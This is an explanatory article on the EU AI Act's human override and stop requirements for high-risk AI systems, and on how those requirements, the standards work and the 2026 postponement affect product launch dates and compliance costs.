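# Human override requirements for high-risk AI and their effect on launch dates

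## What human override is and how it can delay a launch

Human override is any function that lets a person disregard, change, reverse or stop what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. A recruiter who sets aside a program's ranking of job applicants overrides it, as does a driver who takes the wheel back from a driver-assistance system. Laws in several jurisdictions require such functions where an AI system's errors can do serious harm. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires them for high-risk systems. These are systems that must meet special requirements because they have a listed use, such as hiring, or are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

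An override requirement can delay a launch because much of the work to meet it has to happen before the product goes on sale. The effect depends on what the person overseeing the system must be able to do and on what else the company is waiting for. If a company needs another four months to finish its model and can build a stop button in that time, the launch date does not change.

### In the loop and on the loop

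Engineers and lawyers describe the person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a car may propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same car may pick a new route around a traffic jam without asking, and the driver can overrule it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a similar car to draw the distinction, calling the driver a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route.

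The arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the driver is looking out of the side window, the car does not change lanes, but it does take the detour. Similarly, a program that pays an invoice once a clerk clicks "approve" has a human in the loop. A program that displays the invoice and pays it after ten minutes unless the clerk objects has a human on the loop, though the two screens might be nearly identical. Some actions happen too fast for either arrangement. Baum and Laux's car brakes by itself in an emergency before anyone could correct it, so a person can only adjust the braking settings beforehand.

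People use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the human different roles: preventing harm in aviation, authorising grave actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback for further training in machine learning. A vendor's assurance that a human is in the loop is therefore of little use without knowing what happens when that human does not respond.

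Requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone checks the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop but, according to Baum and Laux, is not overseeing anything. One cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A watchful person on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, may protect the public better than a bored person who must approve every case.

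### Five acts of override

A bank's program for handling loan applications can illustrate what a person might do to an AI system.

- Withhold approval: the program drafts a refusal, and the clerk does not send it.
- Disregard: the program gives the applicant a poor score, and the clerk decides from the file as if the score were not there.
- Change: the program proposes a limit of €2,000, and the clerk makes it €5,000.
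- Reverse: the program has already refused the loan, and the clerk reopens the case and grants it.
- Stop: a manager notices that the program is refusing everyone from one postcode and shuts it off.

A person can withhold approval only where there is a human in the loop, meaning that the system needs approval before it acts. The powers to reverse the system's actions and to stop it matter most where the system acts by itself. One person may have several of these powers. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes air traffic controllers who receive advice from an AI system. A controller can reject or adjust a recommendation, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or temporarily disable some of the system's functions and return to manual procedures.

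A human can override a decision only while it can still be changed. For example, a weekly audit of a bank's refusals may improve future decisions, but reviewers can override past refusals only if someone can still reopen them.

### Why stopping is not always safe

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act calls for a stop procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, which is a condition in which the stopped system does no harm, such as a car at rest out of traffic. The Act calls for this because shutting off some systems is dangerous. If a system is driving a car at 120 km/h in the fast lane and nobody is ready to steer, shutting it off could kill people, whereas stopping a loan program leaves some applicants waiting.

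*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) turns the idea into a technical requirement for fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must be able to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends in a "minimal risk condition", a stable standstill that reduces the risk of a crash. An on-board or remote operator may request the manoeuvre but may not drive, and the system keeps driving until the vehicle has stopped. The manufacturer therefore has to develop and test the stop function like any other driving capability.

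The vehicle's final stopping place is harder to specify in advance. Proposed guidance for new United Nations rules on automated driving, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists possible outcomes such as stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and the system's capabilities. The UN rules are still a draft. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July 2026 and gave governments six months from its notification to object.

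A system can keep working in its safe state, as an insulin pump shows. Gaube and colleagues describe systems for people with type 1 diabetes in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background flow of insulin, often while the user sleeps. Too much insulin can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, so the user needs a way to interrupt the software. But people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin around the clock, and a pump that halts can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. These systems therefore offer a manual mode, in which the automation stops and the user takes over the dosing. Similarly, many air traffic control organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft if the main system fails.

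### Who has to act and who checks

The EU AI Act divides the work of human override between two kinds of organisation, both defined in *Article 3*. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks CVs and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and has to build the means of override, while the chain is the deployer and has to find people to use them. Launch in the EU corresponds to "placing on the market", which is the first supply of a system there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free.

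Regimes differ greatly in who verifies the result and when. The contrast is clearest for cars. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, the EU requires type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model or component before it is sold. The United States relies on self-certification, which means the maker declares compliance and the authority checks after the product is in use. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells manufacturers in its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) that it does not certify any vehicle as meeting the federal standards.

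NHTSA has also argued, in *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016), that self-certification brings new safety technology to market sooner because it saves the time and money that type approval spends on government-mandated testing. The agency is praising its own system, but the point about time is hard to dispute, since the maker does not have to wait for a permit. The maker instead takes on a risk after launch, because it must notify owners and provide a remedy if the vehicle turns out not to comply or to have a safety defect.

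The EU AI Act uses a conformity assessment to show, before sale, that a product meets EU requirements. The provider can sometimes carry out this assessment itself, so a launch does not always have to wait for an outside body.

### Four sources of delay

The time needed to build an override function depends on what it must let a person do. A provider may need to do almost nothing to let a clerk disregard a score. Reversing an action takes more work because the software must keep a record of how things stood before it acted, and some actions, such as giving a dose of insulin, cannot be undone even with a record. A stop function takes little work to build for a loan program but a lot for a car, for the reasons above.

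A provider may then have to test whether people can use what it has built. Gaube and colleagues break this ability into parts that can fail separately. The right information has to reach the person, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and time to intervene. The test needs realistic mistakes for people to catch, and the most realistic ones come from the finished model, so testing tends to happen late in a project. Gaube and colleagues also report that changes to air traffic control systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers work with them. It is also difficult to say in advance when a test of human oversight is over because, as Baum and Laux point out, no ground truth exists for "safe enough".

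Outside approval adds a wait whose length the company does not control. This wait usually comes after the other work, because the authority wants to examine a finished product and its test results.

The last source of delay is the need to find and train people to oversee the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that operators learn how the system works and practise on examples of its failures. Some systems need a specialist, such as a radiologist for software that reads scans. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that high-risk uses call for more formal and fail-safe oversight than low-risk ones, which presumably means more staff and longer preparation.

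Poland's public employment service launched an algorithm without that preparation. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

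Deployers do most of the hiring and training. This work can delay when a hospital or an employer starts using a product without delaying when the provider puts it on sale. If the provider runs the service itself, the two dates are the same.

### When the work moves the launch date

Teams do much of the work on override at the same time, so adding up the weeks spent on it would overstate the delay. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, summarises its guidance on project schedules in *Ten Best Practices*. The summary defines the critical path as the longest sequence of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest date a project can finish. A task off that path has float, the amount of time it can slip before the finish date moves.

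In an invented example, a company begins work on a product in week 0 and will have its model ready in week 20. If it had no override duty and no approval to wait for, it could launch that week.

| Task (invented figures) | Weeks | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the model | 0 to 20 | Week 20 |
| Build a stop function alongside it | 0 to 10 | Week 20 |
| Test with users, which needs the finished model | 20 to 28 | Week 28 |
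| Obtain outside approval, which needs the test results | 28 to 80 | Week 80 |

The stop function takes ten weeks of work and has ten weeks of float, so it would not delay the launch even if it took twice as long. If it took 23 weeks, the user test could not start until week 23, and everything after it would slip by three weeks. The eight-week user test moves the launch from week 20 to week 28, and the 52-week approval moves it to week 80. Training the operators adds no further delay if the company does it while the authority deliberates.

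Even so, the override duty may have delayed this product by much less than 60 weeks, or not at all. If the authority had to approve the product anyway, for reasons unrelated to override, and would take the same 52 weeks, the company could launch in week 72 without the duty. The duty would then add only the eight weeks of user testing. If a data protection review also ran from week 20 to week 85, the product would launch in week 85 with or without the duty. In either case, press reports might well blame "AI regulation" for the whole wait.

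A late launch is therefore weak evidence about override until one knows what the company was waiting for. The same four questions apply to the AI Act, to hiring tools, medical software and cars, and to chatbots and the models behind them:

1. What must the human be able to do?
2. Who verifies it, and when?
3. What did the duty do to the launch date, apart from other causes such as data protection law?
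4. What differs between markets? A company may sell the same product everywhere on different dates, or it may make a market version, a build whose behaviour differs because of the rules in the place of sale.

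## The EU AI Act's requirements for overriding and stopping high-risk systems

The EU AI Act splits its rules on human override between two articles. Article 14 sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, and the provider must make this possible before the system goes on sale. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee the system. Neither article applies until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which did not change the wording of either article.

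There is still little official explanation of that wording. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Guidance on how to comply was to follow. For now, the most detailed public material on Article 14 is a non-binding Spanish guide and the contents list of a draft European standard.

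### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses fall under eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox sets out in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A narrow exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm.

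Other AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. A system falls in this group if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices among the regulated products. The July 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that predicts where a lift will be called next would probably not count, but one that detects a child in its doorway would.

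Article 14 does not apply directly to a further group of products, including cars and aircraft. Matching requirements are to be added later to the laws for those sectors. The amendments moved machinery into this group, so a factory robot maker's override duties will be set out in machinery law. The Commission must add those duties in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by involving people in its decisions, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. An American firm that sells a hiring tool in the EU must therefore build in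 a way for customers there to override it, and can then decide whether to offer that feature at home as well.

### Oversight in proportion to the risk

Paragraph 1 of Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes providing suitable "human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alarms and controls that a person uses to monitor and act on the system.

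Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It supplements those requirements, so a provider cannot skip them and rely on users to catch the system's mistakes.

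Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system that refuses benefit claims by itself needs more oversight than one that drafts recommendations for an official. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a hiring tool, for instance, the provider might build a button that restores a rejected applicant to the list, and might also instruct employers to have a second recruiter review the rejections every week.

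Whether the provider builds an oversight measure into the system or assigns it to the deployer affects the launch date. The provider has to finish a built-in measure before sale, but it only has to identify a deployer's measure by then and can leave the hiring and training to the deployer. A provider in a hurry therefore has a reason to assign as much as it can to deployers. The law limits this by requiring the measures to be proportionate to the risk, and a deployer cannot add a stop function to software that has none.

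### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 contains the core of the duty. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
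- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities concern knowledge and attention, and the other two concern control over the system. That control is of little use without the knowledge, because a clerk who cannot tell that a credit score is wrong has no reason to set it aside. "Override" in point (d) is narrower than human override in general. It appears with "disregard" and "reverse", so it presumably means replacing the system's output with one's own decision.

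All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The phrase allows for systems in which one of them makes little sense, such as the ability to reverse an action that is physically irreversible. A provider and an authority may disagree about what is proportionate, and no court or guideline has yet settled the point.

### No general duty to approve every output

Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to step in, which a system can satisfy with a human on the loop. The power to reverse an output presupposes that some outputs take effect first. Where the legislators wanted advance approval, they required it explicitly, in paragraph 5's rule on biometric identification.

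AESIA's (2025) guide to human oversight is not legally binding, and its recommendation goes further than the text of the Act. AESIA regards a human in the loop as the usual choice for high-risk uses, even where the volume of actions is large, because damage to a person's rights may be hard to undo. It is less favourable to a human on the loop, its term for a person who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. But it also concedes that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one.

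AESIA leaves the choice of arrangement to the deployer, who knows the setting, but the provider has to build the technical means for it. This creates extra work for a provider with many kinds of customer. If a city wants its officials to approve every grant and a ministry wants to review grants afterwards, the provider needs software that supports both.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

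The exception in paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name. The deployer may not act or decide on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium were lawfully using such a system to find banned visitors, a guard could not turn someone away based on a match that only one colleague had confirmed.

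The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face or a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. This exclusion appears in the text of Annex III that the civil liberties group Statewatch reproduces in its *Annex I*.

A second exclusion, which removes much of what remains, is that the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, but police and border officers may have only moments to act, which is the best argument for the exception. Because national law can decide the matter, the same police system could need a lock that waits for two confirmations in one EU country but not in another. The rest of Article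 14 still applies in both.

### Competent people with authority

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A junior recruiter, for example, may be competent enough to see that a ranking is wrong but lack the authority to change it. The Polish employment advisers described earlier had the formal power to override their algorithm but little training or support, so an employment service like theirs would have trouble meeting this standard.

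According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The logs support override because someone can use them to find the decisions that need reversing. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources. The Act doesn't specify how many overseers each system needs or set a minimum number of training hours.

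The July 2026 amendments relaxed Article 4, which had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

### An insulin pump under Article 14

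AESIA uses a hypothetical insulin pump to show what the abilities mean in practice. Sensors collect the patient's blood values, and the system proposes the next dose. The doctor in charge approves or adjusts the dose, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount and administers it. This example has a human in the loop, unlike the real systems in the previous section that adjust insulin while the user sleeps.

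To understand and monitor the pump, the doctor needs to see in medical terms whether the doses are working as intended, and the technicians who maintain the software need the same information in technical terms. Someone also has to follow the incoming measurements and handle alerts, which either the system or the patient can trigger. In AESIA's example of what could otherwise happen, a physical fault in the device produces false blood values, the system proposes a wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A doctor can guard against this only if they know that the software depends on the sensor and may not detect a fault in it.

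AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should notice the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer runs the exercise before the pump goes into use and again in training, and analyses how people respond. The mode must work only in a test environment, because a planted mistake could lead to a real dosing error in live treatment. One weakness is that doctors who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they would after dozens of routine approvals.

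For interpretation, AESIA refers to techniques from its transparency guide: moving from the general picture to the details, adapting the language to the reader, and showing counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. The doctor might learn, for instance, that the system would have proposed four units instead of six if the last glucose reading had been lower, and would then know to double-check that reading.

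The doctor can disregard a proposal and work out the dose alone, override it by entering another amount, or decide that this patient should not use the system. Reversing an approved dose is harder, because the doctor can withdraw it only until the patient injects it and after that can only treat the effects. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. Such a record would also show whether a doctor has ever changed a proposed dose.

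AESIA wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, and a continuity plan for the work the system was doing. An off switch alone would not satisfy Article 14, which requires the system to stop in a safe state, and a pump that simply halts is not in one. This is simple to solve in AESIA's design because switching off the software stops only its proposals, and the doctor can keep prescribing by hand. If the same company sold a pump that dosed automatically, meeting the same legal requirement would take far more work before launch, because the company would need to develop a manual mode and test the handover to it.

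The duty can be much easier to meet, as in AESIA's other example, a system that proposes amounts of public aid for families. An official examines each proposal and sets the final amount. The forced error is an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. If the official misses a mistake, they can still correct the award later. If the system is stopped, families wait while officials go through the files themselves.

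### What the draft standard covers

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a harmonised standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. It is for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market, according to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body DIN published the draft's contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show the draft's topics but not its requirements. The table matches these topics to Article 14.

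| Part of Article 14 | Topics in the draft's headings |
|---|---|
| Measures in proportion to risk | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; overload and conflict |
| Ways of overseeing the system | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
| Measures left to the deployer | Conditions and documentation; limitations on residual risk; notifications |
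| Automation bias | Awareness; testing |
| Interpretation of outputs | Support for interpretation; training material |
| Disregard, override, reverse | A separate heading for each |
| Halt in a safe state | Safe state transition |
| Two-person biometric check | Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; independence and competency of reviewers |

Several of these topics, including reaction time, do not appear by name in Article 14. A person who needs twenty seconds to understand an alarm cannot use a stop button to prevent harm that occurs after two. The heading on technical infeasibility covers systems in which nobody could intervene in real time, such as a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Overload is a problem for someone who watches many systems at once or receives more alerts than they can examine.

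The three ways of overseeing a system differ in when the person pays attention. In retrospective review, the person looks at what the system has already done. In alert-triggered intervention, the person steps in when a signal alerts them, and in continuous monitoring, they watch throughout. None of these headings refers to approving each output in advance. Only the biometric part of the draft has a heading about stopping unreviewed outputs from going further, which fits the reading of Article 14 above.

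The standard has separate headings for disregarding, overriding, reversing and reaching a safe state, which suggests that a provider following it would have to treat these as distinct functions and that a single "override" button would not be enough.

The draft standard is behind the law it is meant to support. In December 2025, AESIA still described human oversight as part of prEN 18229-1, a joint draft with logging and transparency. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), recorded Part 3 as a new project on 11 March 2026. DIN published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October 2026, when the public enquiry closed. National members and interested parties can comment during that stage, and the public listings show no later one.

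Normally the committee would next work through the comments and put the text to a formal vote. For the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have made an exception that lets them skip the vote after a positive enquiry and address the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (ETUC, 2025) also reports strict time limits for resolving comments. Part 3 became a separate project only after these decisions, but it may well benefit from them because it covers a subject from the same programme. Deferring the comments means that the first edition may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

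After the standard is published, the European Commission reviews whether it reflects the Act. The presumption of compliance takes effect only when the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that doubts a provider's stop function then has to show that it falls short. Without the presumption, the provider has to show that the function meets the general wording of Article 14.

### Who checks before sale

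Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own compliance through "internal control" in every Annex III area except biometrics, so hiring tools, credit scoring and exam software need no outside assessor. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to check that the product complies, including with Article 14, and confirms that its development process and plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The process resembles American self-certification for cars. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later.

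For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Applying "common specifications", technical rules the Commission can write to fill a gap in the standards, gives the provider the same choice. Without either, the provider must use a notified body. If prEN 18229-3 still lacks its citation when the duties begin, and no common specifications replace it, that alone could add an outside assessment to the launch of a biometric system. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

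AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which then also covers the Act's requirements. If a notified body already has to examine the product, it examines human oversight as well, and the launch is delayed only by the extra time this takes, as in the example of the 52-week approval in the previous section. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, they may use this option for high-risk AI only if such standards, or common specifications, also cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The same paragraph of Article 43 adds that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. These two provisions are hard to reconcile while the standard on oversight is missing.

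The amendments could also exempt some products from parts of Article 14. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. A manufacturer that starts designing its override functions now does not know whether it will have to comply with Article 14 or only with the law for its sector.

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any required outside assessment of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and of certain systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same company. The Office entrusts the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

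How an assessor should judge human oversight is less clear. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the requirements into concrete checks. The assessor confirms that an operator can take control at any time, assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and looks for tamper-evident logs of its actions. The paper distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human agency and oversight are controls, while its robustness checks include several tests, such as exposing the system to extreme loads. An assessor using only the oversight checks could confirm that an override exists, but not whether tired operators with a long queue ever use it. AESIA's forced errors would come closer to showing this,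 and the draft standard's testing for automation bias might too.

### When an update needs a new assessment

A provider that changes a high-risk system after launch may have to repeat the assessment. It must do so if the change is a "substantial modification", which Article 3 of the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The duty applies even if only the existing deployer uses the new version.

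Changes to the override functions can easily meet this definition, because Article 14 is among the requirements. If the maker of AESIA's pump removed the doctor's approval and let the software dose by itself, it would change how people oversee the system and what they need to stop it. The maker would then need a new assessment, unless it had planned for the change in the original one. Fixing a spelling mistake on the doctor's screen would not count. A new underlying model is a harder case, since it may make mistakes that the doctors have not learned to recognise.

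Providers can avoid repeating the assessment by planning changes ahead. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The pump's maker could, for instance, describe how the software will adapt to each patient and within what limits, and have that adaptation assessed once. This means more work before the first launch but makes later updates faster. The benefit is greatest where a notified body is involved, because each new assessment could mean another wait, whereas a provider under internal control repeats only its own checks.

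Deployers can also become subject to Article 14. For example, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool, or puts its own brand on it, becomes the provider and takes over the provider's obligations. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

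## The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules and the cost of compliance

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law took effect and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. So no product can have launched late in the EU because the Act's human override requirement was already in force, although some companies may have held products back while they prepared for it.

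### Fixed dates instead of a conditional start

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), began as a Commission proposal in November 2025. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once standards or other compliance aids were available, and by a set date at the latest. For listed uses that date was December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The final law kept the date but no longer tied the start to the availability of compliance aids. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

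A company can plan a launch more easily around a fixed date than around whenever a standard is ready. But it now risks having to comply without a standard on human oversight, because the duties begin in December 2027 even if that standard is still missing. The Commission's version would have reduced this risk.

The postponement delayed Article 14 without changing its content. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, states that the amendments would not affect the substantive requirements for each level of risk.

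### Late standards and late authorities

According to the law's recitals, the delay was due to missing standards, common specifications and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

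In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure by letting standards skip the final vote. They also asked their AI committee to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October 2026, only one had come out, a standard on quality management systems, and the European Parliamentary Research Service listed the rest as still under development.

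That first standard gives a rough idea of how long the human oversight standard might take. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to open the public enquiry on the quality management draft within weeks, and the finished standard appeared about a year later. The human oversight draft went out for comment in August 2026. At the same pace, the finished version would appear in the summer of 2027, leaving the Commission four or five months to review it and cite it in the Official Journal before the duties begin. Another delay like the earlier ones would use up that time.

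Official guidance on how to comply is also late. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to explain how manufacturers can combine the Act's requirements with existing product law. It sets no deadline for the guidelines on applying Article 14.

The slow creation of national authorities could affect launch dates more directly. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities, and many missed the deadline. Some of these authorities designate notified bodies, and Commission staff warned that delays in designation could keep companies from placing products on the market or make them pay extra to use a notified body in another country. A firm could be unable to sell a product even if its stop function was finished and well tested. Most providers of listed systems, including makers of hiring and credit tools, would avoid this problem because they assess their own systems.

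According to a recital in the Omnibus, notified bodies that already work under product laws, such as those for medical devices, may under certain conditions assess high-risk AI for 18 months after the Omnibus takes effect. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. Manufacturers can have products assessed early, but a body that has not obtained its own designation under the AI Act by the end of the period could have to stop these assessments just as demand rises.

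### Systems already on the market

For some systems, the postponement amounts to an exemption. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without the human oversight features that Article 14 requires, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The Act's bans on certain AI practices apply regardless.

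Article 111 sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III", but that chapter has several dates, and its rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. A recital refers to systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply, so the cut-off is presumably 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Under the same recital, the exemption covers a "type and model". If a company lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, it may sell further units of the same design afterwards without new certification. This is easier to apply to a device with a model number than to a program that runs on the provider's servers and has no units. For such a program, a single paying customer before the cut-off would probably be enough to qualify.

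Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. If a public employment service and a private recruitment agency bought the same ranking program in 2027 and its design never changed, only the employment service would need a version that meets Article 14.

Article 111 gives companies a reason to launch early. Suppose a provider will have its hiring tool ready in October 2027 but needs four more months to build and test the override functions. If the duties covered every system on the market, the provider would have to delay the launch until February 2028, or launch in October, withdraw the tool in December and bring it back later. With the exemption, it can launch in October without the functions and never add them. In that case, the override duty would not delay the launch and might bring it forward.

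If many companies rush products out in the autumn of 2027, it will be harder to measure delay later. Fewer products will launch in early 2028, and a simple comparison of the two periods would make the Act appear to have slowed launches, even though some of the missing products would already be on sale.

After the cut-off, providers have a reason to avoid significant design changes, but it is unclear which changes count as significant. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the term for a change that requires a new assessment. But applying that definition requires knowing whether the provider foresaw the change in its original assessment, and an exempt system never had one. The provider of an exempt system therefore cannot protect later updates by planning them in advance, as the provider of an assessed system can.

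The rule could discourage makers from improving human override. If the maker of an exempt credit tool adds a way to reverse decisions, an authority might regard this as a significant change to the design. The maker would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data and documentation. It could avoid that risk by leaving the function out. It could also freeze the EU product at its 2027 design while updating it elsewhere, which would leave the EU with a separate version even though no one had written different software for Europe.

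How long a company can keep a design unchanged depends on the product. A lift component may sell in the same form for a decade, but a hiring tool built on another company's language model may have to switch models when that company retires the one it uses. The switch could end the exemption.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), on the news site Auton AI News, reports that buyers increasingly ask software suppliers for contractual assurances of compliance, and an exempt tool would be hard to sell to them. But some employers may like an exempt tool. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer using the tool would not have to assign trained overseers under Article 26.

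### What compliance is supposed to cost

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with Article 14. The European Commission conceded in 2025 that it had no reliable calculations of what the Act costs businesses, because most of the rules did not yet apply. Its figures come mainly from work done in 2021, before the law existed.

A study for the Commission that year estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the total investment in it, according to a summary by DataGuidance, a regulatory research service. That puts the total investment at about €176,000. The estimate covers human oversight as well as training data, record-keeping, information for users, and accuracy and robustness.

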